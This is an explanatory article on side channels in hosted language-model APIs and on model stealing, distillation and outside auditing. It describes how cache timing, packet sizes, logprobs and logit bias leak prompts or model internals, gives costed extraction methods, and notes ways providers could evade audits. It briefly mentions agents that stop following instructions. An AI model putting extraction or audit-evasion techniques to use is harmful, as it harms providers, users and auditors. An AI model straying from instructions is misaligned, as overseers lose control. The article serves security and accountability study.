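# Side channels in hosted language models: security leaks and means of outside scrutiny

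## What a hosted language model reveals besides its answers

A hosted language model runs on the servers of a company, called the provider, that sells access to it over the internet. The best-known providers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but many smaller firms sell access to models that other companies have released openly. Some customers type into a chat window, while others write programs that send prompts to the model and receive its answers through an interface called an API. Neither group receives a copy of the model, and the provider decides how much to tell them about it.

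Providers disclose little about their models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and that Google withheld similar details about PaLM 2. Companies usually explain this by saying that models are expensive to train in a competitive market and that a system is easier to attack when its details are known.

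Besides its answers, a hosted language model reveals how long each answer takes to arrive, the size of the messages that carry it and the number of tokens used. From such signals, outsiders have inferred parts of a model's design, other customers' prompts and the subjects of encrypted conversations. Rivals and spies can use these signals, and so can auditors, meaning anyone outside the provider who tests a model or service to check claims about it. A timing test or a set of token probabilities may be the best evidence an auditor has about which model a company is really serving.

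### Processing the prompt

The provider's software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to Carlini and colleagues, Meta's 2023 LLaMA models have 32,000 and GPT-4 has about 100,000. Providers charge by the token, so they give customers a count.

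The model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce any of the answer. Any customer can measure the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. Some providers make this easier by including a server-side timing in their responses. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found such a timing in more than half the APIs they tested, often in undocumented fields. Network delays and server load vary, so a single fast or slow response proves little.

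Part of the delay depends on the prompt cache. Many prompts begin the same way. For example, a company's support bot may put the same two pages of instructions before every customer's question. The provider can store the intermediate results from processing those pages and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way, instead of processing the pages again. The prompts must match from the first token. "Summarise this lease for the tenant" and "Summarise this lease for the landlord" share an opening, although a real cache needs a longer one. Adding "Kindly" to the front of either sentence would prevent a match. Reuse does not change the answer in the usual kind of chat model, where the computation for each token depends only on the tokens before it. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, the company caches prompts automatically on its recent models and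 by default keeps each entry for at least 30 minutes.

A cache hit shortens the time to first token, so the delay can reveal something about earlier prompts. The privacy risk depends on who shares the cache. Gu and colleagues distinguish per-user caches, caches shared within an organisation, and global caches shared by all customers. People can learn only about their own earlier prompts from a per-user cache, but with a global cache, a stranger's prompt can speed up the response to someone else's. In late 2024, the researchers found global sharing at seven providers.

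### Choosing a token

Inside the model, the prompt ends up as a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its length is the hidden dimension, which ranged from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models and gives a rough idea of a model's size. The last layer turns this vector into a much longer list, with one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are logits. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

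probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₗ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and l is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is zero for a token that is certain to come next and more negative for less likely tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens and the prompt was "The sky is".

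| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability after adding 2 to the logit of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.422 |
| grey | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.155 |
| green | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.422 |

The logprobs are the logits with the same number, here 2.41, subtracted from every score, so the differences between scores stay the same. A customer who receives logprobs therefore has the model's raw scores except for that one constant, and these reveal more about the model's internals than its text does. Carlini and colleagues used outputs of this kind to recover the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

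The last column shows the effect of a logit bias, an API setting that lets the user raise or lower the score of chosen tokens before the model picks one. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. A bias of 1 makes a token slightly more likely, −100 bans it, and 100 forces it. Developers might use the setting to keep a word out of answers or to restrict a classifier to "yes" and "no". They can also learn something about the model from it, because they know the size of the bias and can see how the output changed.

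The server then samples a token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Even an API that returns only text therefore reveals something about the distribution. In the example, a customer who sent the prompt a thousand times would see "blue" about 665 times, though this is a slow and expensive way to estimate a probability that a logprob gives immediately. Many APIs also offer a temperature setting, which makes the draws more or less random, but according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the company's newer Claude models reject any change to it.

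Access to logprobs has narrowed too. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for logprobs whenever reasoning is on, which it always is for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of the company's other models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, can run with reasoning off. But users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off got some logprobs and some unexplained server errors, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

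Google changed course faster. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented logprobs as a new feature for developers. Later a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why newer models returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic has never offered logprobs, according to an article that O'Reilly republished. The article calls these restrictions a policy choice, because anyone who runs an openly released model can read the values.

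### Sending the answer

A long answer takes a while to finish, so chat services commonly stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. The answer crosses the network as a long series of small encrypted messages. Encryption hides the text but does not by itself hide the messages' sizes or arrival times, and longer pieces of text make longer messages. An eavesdropper who can see the encrypted traffic between a user and a provider, but cannot decrypt it, can therefore record a pattern of sizes and times that closely follows the answer. Researchers have inferred the topics of conversations from such patterns.

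OpenAI pads its streamed messages with random characters to even out their sizes and describes the padding as "a mitigation to certain side-channel attacks". The padding is on by default, but customers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

The gaps between tokens depend partly on hardware and software. OpenAI, for example, sells an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-6.1 Sol designed to shorten them. They also depend on the text if the provider uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one step. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Data Privacy* that predictable text leads to more accepted guesses and so to a faster stream. An outsider who times the stream may therefore learn something about the service, the text, or a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

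### Hidden reasoning and the bill

Many current models produce a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that charging customers for tokens they could not see was new. OpenAI still shows at most a summary of the trace, bills the reasoning as output and reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, which can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If a request reaches its token limit during the reasoning, the customer can be charged without receiving a visible answer.

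Anthropic does not return the raw trace either. A separate model writes a summary, and newer Claude models leave out even that unless the customer asks for it. The customer pays for the full trace in every case, so the number of tokens billed does not match the number shown. However, most models and providers do make the reasoning text available, according to *Reasoning Tokens* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers.

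According to a forum answer in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, OpenAI counts 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer as about 3,300 output tokens. The customer can recount the tokens in the answer but has only the provider's figure for the reasoning tokens.

Reasoning also makes response times harder to interpret. The trace comes before the answer, so a long wait for the first visible word may be caused by a long trace, a long prompt, a cache miss or a busy server.

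### What makes a signal a side channel

In computer security, a side channel is a signal that a system produces as it works and that reveals information its designers meant to keep hidden. A system can leak information this way even when its official output is correct and harmless. For example, a chip that takes slightly longer with one secret key than with another reveals something about the key. Gu and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two well-known attacks on computer processors that exploited the difference in speed between accessing data in a cache and data outside it. Du and colleagues apply the term to chatbots and sort the known attacks by the signal they use: generation speed, the prompt cache, or the size and timing of network packets.

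Logprobs do not fit this definition because they are a documented output that the customer requests and the provider chooses to send. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction by assuming an attacker who sees only the prompt and the API's response, and by explicitly ruling out timing side channels. Logprobs are a side channel only in the looser sense of an official output that reveals more than the provider intended. The effect of a logit bias is a side channel in the same sense, as are reported token counts when someone uses them to learn about anything other than the bill.

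The looser sense is useful because the harm or the benefit to outsiders can be much the same, but the remedies differ. A provider can withdraw a documented output by changing its API. Timing differences come from optimisations such as caching, so removing them means giving up some of the computation saved for the provider and the time saved for the customer.

### Whose secret it is, and who can see it

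Discussions of "leaks" often group together information that belongs to different people. A model's architecture, size and reasoning traces are the provider's secrets. Companies guard the traces partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Prompts and conversations are the secrets of users, who have no say in how the provider designs its cache. Providers also hold information that paying customers have a claim to know, above all which model answers their requests and how many tokens it used. A customer who pays for a large model usually cannot see whether the provider has served a different or cheaper one, a practice called model substitution.

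Observers also differ in their access. A paying user chooses the prompts, sees everything the API returns and can repeat a measurement as often as the budget allows. Auditors are often paying users. An eavesdropper can monitor network traffic without an account, for example by controlling a wifi router or working at an internet company.

Other people share a machine or a cache with the target. Carlini and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers, whereas their own queries from outside reached only the last layer. Getting onto the same server may be difficult, but where a provider runs a global cache, every paying user shares it.

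| Signal | Who can observe it | What it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs and the effect of logit bias | Paying user | The model's size and design; which model is answering |
| Time to first token | Paying user, including one who shares a cache; eavesdropper | Other users' prompts; the model's design; the provider's caching policy |
| Gaps between tokens | Paying user; eavesdropper | How the provider serves the model; how predictable the text is |
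| Packet sizes | Eavesdropper | The content of a conversation |
| Reported token counts | Paying user | The length of the hidden reasoning; whether the bill is right |

The same measurement can serve an attacker and a customer. Gu and colleagues timed how long hosted models took to return their first token, and showed that a stranger could in principle use these timings to learn about other people's prompts. The timings also gave them evidence about the undisclosed architecture of an OpenAI model. Customers could learn from the same results how widely providers were sharing their caches, which the providers did not always state.

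## Three views: close the leaks, keep them, or replace them

The same signal can help both a thief and a customer, so people disagree about what providers should do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and some security researchers want to close the leaks. Others would keep some of them, mainly logprobs and reasoning traces, so that customers can check what they are buying. A third group would give auditors proper access to models and services, so that they have less reason to rely on leaks. Someone can hold different views about different signals, such as wanting to keep logprobs but stop encrypted chats from leaking anything.

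### Closing the leaks

The case for closing leaks grew out of research on model stealing, which means recovering a model's parameters, design or behaviour by querying it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied prediction services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Customers could upload data, train a model on it and pay for each prediction. The models were tiny by today's standards, and a typical one sorted its inputs into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. Most of the services returned a confidence value with each answer.

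Those confidence values were enough to copy the models. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the confidence p depends on the input numbers x₁ to x_d in a fixed way:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

The customer chooses the inputs and sees p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant β. Each query gives one equation, and d + 1 queries with random inputs are almost always enough to find them. A model with 20 inputs would take 21 queries.

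Tramèr and colleagues also copied decision trees, using a different method. They trained the target models in their own accounts. Copying one model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The slowest attack they reported, on BigML, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. In each case the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They suggested that an attacker might want to avoid paying for predictions or to learn about the private data used to train the model. If the model detected spam or malware, a copy could also help someone evade it.

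The obvious remedy was to return only the category and withhold the confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defense and could still make copies that agreed with several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Copying a small neural network took about 108,000 queries, and the researchers were unsure whether a larger attack would save anyone money.

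Over the next few years researchers tried model stealing on many other systems. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) cites attacks on image-translation models, on systems that learn by trial and error, and on services that used BERT, an early language model from Google. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim to match a model's accuracy on some task from those that aim to copy its behavior on every input. By 2020 researchers could reconstruct small neural networks almost exactly by making tiny changes to the input numbers and measuring how the output changed. This was hard to scale up to commercial language models, because they take tokens, which nobody can change by a tiny amount, and were orders of magnitude larger than anything researchers had copied this way.

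Carlini and colleagues made progress in 2024 by aiming for much less. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation they could not determine. They treated the leak as a security flaw. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything, warned other providers, deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should document such leaks openly because they exist whether or not anyone reports them. They thought malicious people would probably find this one too, since a second group had found it at about the same time.

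Providers now give several reasons for closing leaks, including commercial ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude on a large scale. It argues that distillation lets a competitor acquire another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also sees distillation as a threat to US export controls on advanced chips, since a lab that cannot train a strong model from scratch may be able to copy parts of one.

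Another reason is safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation* that a copy can acquire a model's core abilities without its safeguards. For example, a model trained on a stronger model's programming answers may become good at programming but learn little or nothing of the original's safety training. Anthropic expects the same of copied models and worries about their use in cyberattacks and bioweapons development, especially if the copier releases the model openly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also presents the problem as one of safety. These fears are reasonable, but neither Anthropic's February post nor the Forum's brief includes tests of what copied models will and will not do.

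Reasoning traces are a further concern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a trace can contain information withheld from the final answer. Knowing a model's design might also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a stolen last layer could improve other attacks on the same model, although they saw no immediate practical consequences.

Users' privacy is a separate argument for closing leaks, and for some signals it is the strongest one. If a shared prompt cache or the sizes of encrypted packets reveal what somebody asked a chatbot, the victim is another user, who probably does not know about the risk. Privacy gives a provider a good reason to separate its customers' caches or pad its packets, but no reason to withhold logprobs from customers asking about their own prompts.

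The main objection to closing leaks is that honest customers lose useful information while determined copiers find another way. The Forum's own list of distillation methods includes training on a model's collected answers, which requires neither logprobs nor reasoning traces. A customer who uses a model in medicine or law has good reason to want both. Logprobs show when a model gave two answers almost equal probability, according to the article that O'Reilly republished. A full reasoning trace can show whether the model misunderstood the question or made a mistake later, a difference that a summary may hide.

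O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes a similar complaint about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. O’Shei argues that the trace, which customers have paid for, often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes or damages something.

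Providers can reply that a defence is worth having if it makes copying slow and expensive, even if some copying continues. The O'Reilly article concedes that without logprobs, distillation takes longer and the copy learns less from each example. According to O’Shei, OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than models trained on summaries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. These results make a fairly good case for protecting reasoning traces and blocking large copying campaigns, but a much weaker one for withholding logprobs.

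### Keeping some leaks for accountability

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) were the second group to find the last-layer leak that year. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they published their own estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension, about 4,096, and suggested that providers might choose to leave the leak open. They preferred to call it a feature rather than a bug to be patched, because it lets outsiders check what a provider is doing.

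Their argument starts from the model's last layer, which multiplies the hidden vector h by a fixed table of numbers W to produce the logits ℓ:

ℓ = Wh

Because the hidden vector is usually much shorter than the list of logits, the model can produce only a small part of the possible lists. In a toy model with two numbers in its hidden vector and three tokens in its vocabulary, each list of three logits is a point in three-dimensional space, and every point the model can produce lies on one plane. A second model with a different W has a plane with a different tilt. Finlayson and colleagues call this plane the model's image and propose using it as a signature.

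They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of openly released models whose developers also published copies saved during training. An output from one saved copy of the smallest model fitted that copy's image but not the images of similar models or of the copies saved just before and after it, so even a little extra training changed the signature.

A customer could use this to learn what kind of change a provider has made. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden instruction at the start of every prompt, or retrained part of the model while leaving the last layer alone. A new image suggests that the provider has retrained the whole model. The same test could expose a company that takes an open model with a non-commercial licence and sells access to it under another name. Honest providers could also use the signature to show customers that a model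 has not changed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test that monitors models for changes at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The test requests a single token of output and tracks the average values of its logprobs. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Cost matters because, according to Chauvin and colleagues, outsiders leave most model updates unmonitored, and a customer who has built a product on a model may notice a change only when the product starts to fail.

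Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits of their methods outweigh the harm to providers. They give reasons but do not measure the benefits or the harm. On the harm, they argue that a competitor who learns a model's hidden dimension cannot use it to recover the last layer fully or to improve its own model, and that recovering full outputs only makes existing kinds of model stealing more efficient.

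The point about the hidden dimension seems right, and Carlini and colleagues could not name an immediate practical harm either. The point about efficiency is weaker. Finlayson and colleagues themselves observe that OpenAI appeared to be relying on the extreme inefficiency of one remaining attack, and that their own method makes that attack affordable. If cost is the main defence, a cheaper attack is a real harm. Their comparison also counts only harm to providers and omits the harm that a copied model without safeguards might do to other people, which Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum emphasise.

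A provider may be able to keep most of the benefit and remove much of the harm by removing logit bias but keeping logprobs. Customers could still detect unannounced changes, because the test that Chauvin and colleagues describe uses ordinary logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias. However, developers would lose a useful way to control what a model writes, and Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might reveal the same information.

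One objection to this approach is that rivals receive the same signal as auditors, and providers cannot easily tell the two apart by their requests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every distillation method on its list also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. The O'Reilly article accepts that distillation is a real risk but argues that secrecy has commercial costs too. Developers who need more information can move to open models, and the article attributes much of the popularity of DeepSeek's R1 model to its openness. This is a sensible answer to a provider worried about losing business, but it does not reduce the danger from copies without safeguards.

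A more serious objection is that the provider controls the signal and can withdraw it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed 11 services in March 2025 and found that four offered no logprobs. They describe limiting information as one way a dishonest provider could avoid detection. Such a provider could also try to recognise an auditor's queries and send only those to the advertised model, returning its genuine logprobs, while using a cheaper model for everyone else.

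A provider can also falsify the signal. Carlini and colleagues suggest that providers defend against theft by adding extra dimensions of random noise to the last layer. When they tried this on GPT-2 Small, an old open model, its hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. The same defence would mislead an auditor. Finlayson and colleagues concede that their test can miss a copied model. If two models' images match, the models almost certainly share a last layer, but a provider that has taken someone else's model can avoid a match by training it slightly further.

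Defenders of the leaks still have a partial answer. Many changes that customers would like to know about involve no elaborate deception. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sends requests to a different version of a model when the usual one is busy. A simple logprob test could catch that, and if the provider stopped offering logprobs, customers would at least notice. But Cai and colleagues conclude that no existing software test is reliable against a provider determined to cheat. Leaks are therefore much more useful for catching careless or quiet changes than for catching fraud.

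### Replacing the leaks with verified access

If outsiders can use a leak only for as long as the provider tolerates it, they might do better to ask for access directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for such access. It focuses mainly on whether models are dangerous or biased, rather than whether customers are getting the right one. It defines black-box access as the ability only to send prompts and read outputs. Access to token probabilities reveals a little more, so the paper classes it as a form of grey-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's parameters and internal calculations and can train it further.

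Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss too much. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it, so a model may seem safe only because of a filter that someone could remove. With deeper access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently or retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability is still there. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model also help auditors decide where to look.

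The obvious worry is that auditors would leak far more than any API does. Casper and colleagues propose several protections:

- **Technical:** Auditors could run their analyses through a special interface that never lets them copy the parameters. They might first develop a test on a mock version of the model and then submit it to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** Auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.
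- **Legal:** Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could bind auditors, as they already do in finance.

The researchers think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

Casper and colleagues' proposal fits well with hardening, because a provider that gives auditors something better than logprobs has less reason to give logprobs to everyone, though the proposal does not ask providers to take anything away from ordinary customers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies a similar idea to everyday service. It describes a system in which a provider proves mathematically that it ran a model honestly, while keeping the model's design, parameters and internal calculations confidential. Cai and colleagues favour attestation, in which secure hardware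 produces a signed statement about which software and model it is running.

This approach has one clear advantage over leaks, because some cheating leaves no trace in the output. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a provider that overstates the number of tokens it used. The answer is the same whether or not the bill is correct, so an auditor can't detect the overcharge through ordinary queries and needs information from inside the service.

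Outside assessment has support well beyond universities. *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), on third-party assessment of leading AI companies, has contributors from METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, and from the product-safety company UL Solutions. There is less agreement on how much access an assessor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system and is less risky than stronger access. The paper leaves open which situations call for more access.

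The strongest objection to verified access is that the auditor needs the provider's consent. Someone who suspects a provider of serving the wrong model would need that provider's help to prove it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives to refuse unless the law requires access. An audit might reveal trade secrets, but also poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. When they wrote in 2024, every outside audit of a leading model that they knew of had been black-box. They also cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which the company argued that auditors would always have better methods than direct access to source code.

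Methods for checking model identity have the same difficulty. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many of them assume access that hosted services do not provide, or depend on the provider to report honestly which model it used. The paper's own method relies only on the reasoning summaries that customers can already see. Attestation also depends on the provider, which has to install the hardware and agree to share the signed statements.

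The usual reply is that governments can require access. Financial auditors, for example, do not depend on companies' goodwill, and in the United States they must follow common standards and rules on independence. A second reply is that leaks also depend on the provider's consent, since a company can stop offering logprobs at any time.

That second reply is fair, but official audits are arranged with the provider in advance, while anyone with an account can run a logprob test unannounced. A dishonest provider therefore has to guess which queries come from an auditor. The order also matters, because a provider that closes its leaks first and offers access later, or never, leaves outsiders with less evidence than they had before.

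### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a company's secrets against a customer's interest in checking the service. But much of it depends on questions that evidence can help answer.

Tramèr and colleagues could copy models without confidence values, and Carlini and colleagues expect providers to find it hard to hide logit information completely in the long run. If a well-funded rival can still get the information by paying more, restrictions mainly hinder customers and researchers with small budgets, but the case for closing leaks is much stronger if the extra cost deters most rivals.

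Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from text alone whether an answer came from a full model or a quantized one, which stores its numbers less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy when they compared entirely different models. Auditors may therefore be able to catch a crude substitution from text alone, but they need logprobs or something better to catch a subtle one.

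Finlayson and colleagues defend access to token probabilities, arguing that the provider loses little and its customers gain. This argument does not apply to leaks through a shared cache or a stream of packets, because those expose another user's information.

**Do the substitutes work?** In a small test, Cai and colleagues found that secure hardware cut a busy server's total output by less than 3%, so speed may be less of an obstacle than persuading providers to adopt it. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for serious audits is an unsolved research problem.

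Carlini and colleagues attacked only the five production models for which they had advance permission. An auditor who asks first gives the provider a chance to refuse or prepare, but one who doesn't ask may look like someone trying to distil the model. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because people were exploiting both to set up fraudulent accounts. Some of the researchers best placed to audit Claude therefore have to pass these stricter checks.

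## What log probabilities reveal about a model's design, and what restricting them changed

Commercial APIs used to offer logprobs routinely. They became less common partly because two groups of researchers used them in early 2024 to uncover details of models' design. Both groups started from the model's last layer, which multiplies the hidden vector h by the table W. This multiplication leaves a pattern in the outputs, and anyone who collects enough outputs can work out how many numbers h contains.

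### Why outputs reveal the hidden dimension

Suppose a toy model has four tokens in its vocabulary, A to D, and only two numbers in its hidden vector. W then has a row of two numbers for each token: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (1, −1) for D. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the hidden vector by that token's row, number by number, and adds the results. If the hidden vector is (2, 1), the logit of C is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the logit of D is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. Three prompts might give these results:

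| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 |

Customers never see the hidden vectors, but a customer who could see the logits would notice that the third row is the sum of the first two. This is because (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying by W preserves sums. Every other possible hidden vector is also a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so its row of logits is the same mixture of the first two rows. The customer will never find more than two independent rows, however many prompts they send, and can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

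If any collection of logit lists from one model is arranged as the rows of a table, the table's rank, or number of independent rows, is at most the model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank equals the hidden dimension if the prompts produce varied enough hidden vectors and the output matrix W has no redundant columns, which is almost always true of large models. To measure a real model's hidden dimension, a researcher sends different prompts until new outputs add no more independent rows.

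Logprobs work almost as well as logits, because the two differ by a constant within each row, and subtracting the row's average removes it. Computers round the numbers they store, so in practice no row is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much each further independent direction contributes, and look for the point where these values suddenly drop almost to zero.

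Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose dimensions they already knew. For a Pythia model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they could not tell the size from fewer than 2,048 prompts, but when they used more, the number of large singular values stayed at 2,048. The answer was right or off by one for five of the six models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but gave a result of 757, and closer inspection showed that the model was using only 757 of them.

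### What researchers extracted in 2024

No commercial API returned the whole list of logits, and OpenAI's gave logprobs for at most five tokens at a time. Users could work out the rest with logit bias. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had pointed out that the smallest bias needed to make a token the most likely one equals the gap between its logit and that of the token that was originally most likely. In the earlier example of "The sky is", a bias of 2 was just enough for "green" to match "blue", so their original logits differed by 2.

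Carlini and colleagues used a faster method that combines logit bias with logprobs and applied it to five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
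| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. The researchers recovered the last layer only from ada and babbage. They did not extract it from the other three models, to avoid exposing those weights, but estimated what doing so would cost. The recovered numbers were typically within 0.001 of the real ones, after the researchers had allowed for an unavoidable ambiguity. Doubling every number in W and halving every number in the hidden vector would leave the logits the same, as would many more complicated changes, so an outsider cannot tell from the outputs which version the company uses.

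The last layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or around 2% of the total of about 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it, because those layers do more than multiply by a fixed table. Nobody could have run a copy of ada from what they recovered. The result was surprising because outsiders had obtained exact parameters of a commercial language model, and had done so for under $20.

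Finlayson and colleagues studied another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, without OpenAI's help. They first checked their method on small Pythia models, where the singular values dropped exactly at the embedding size. Then they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's model, which was harder because OpenAI's servers returned slightly different results for the same request. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

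Their published estimate was nevertheless about 4,096. Designers often choose a power of two for the hidden dimension, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured range. The researchers also argued that errors can only make the measured figure too high, because each corrupted output looks like a new independent direction. About 500 corrupted outputs out of 6,000 would explain the difference.

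This is plausible but not very strong evidence. The measurement supports an upper limit of around 4,650, but the more precise figure depends on a convention that companies don't always follow. Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, and two of the four LLaMA models have dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656.

Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about that many. The total could be much higher if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many blocks of parameters, or "experts", and uses only a few of them at a time.

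OpenAI has retired the oldest of the models, and neither OpenAI nor Google still offers the combination of features that made the extraction so cheap.

### The defences and what they cost users

Carlini and colleagues listed several ways to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Most of them also make the service less useful to customers who have no interest in the model's design.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost to ordinary users |
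|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | They lose fine control over word choice |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | They can ban a word but not make it slightly more or less likely |
| Refuse requests that use both logit bias and logprobs | Makes it about ten times as expensive | They cannot measure directly what a bias did |
| Add random noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
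| Limit the number of biased requests for each prompt | Stops it if the limit is low enough | The provider has to keep and pool records of everyone's requests |
| Look for suspicious patterns of requests | Uncertain, since attackers often evade such systems | Honest customers who send many requests may look suspicious |
| Redesign the last layer | Stops it | The model becomes slower, or the provider has to train a new one |

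Logit bias can control word choice, and researchers have also used it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning without retraining anything. *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (Plaud et al., 2026) uses it to audit a model's calibration, meaning whether answers the model rates as 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. The method needs one request per test question and works on an API that hides its probabilities.

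To enforce a limit on biased requests, the provider would have to compare requests across all its customers, because an attacker could open many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates a serious privacy risk. The limit also has to be the same for models of every size, because a limit that varied with size would reveal the hidden dimension.

Redesigning the last layer would remove the pattern altogether. Finlayson and colleagues consider this the most expensive option, but they say some alternative designs might also fix problems caused by splitting text into tokens.

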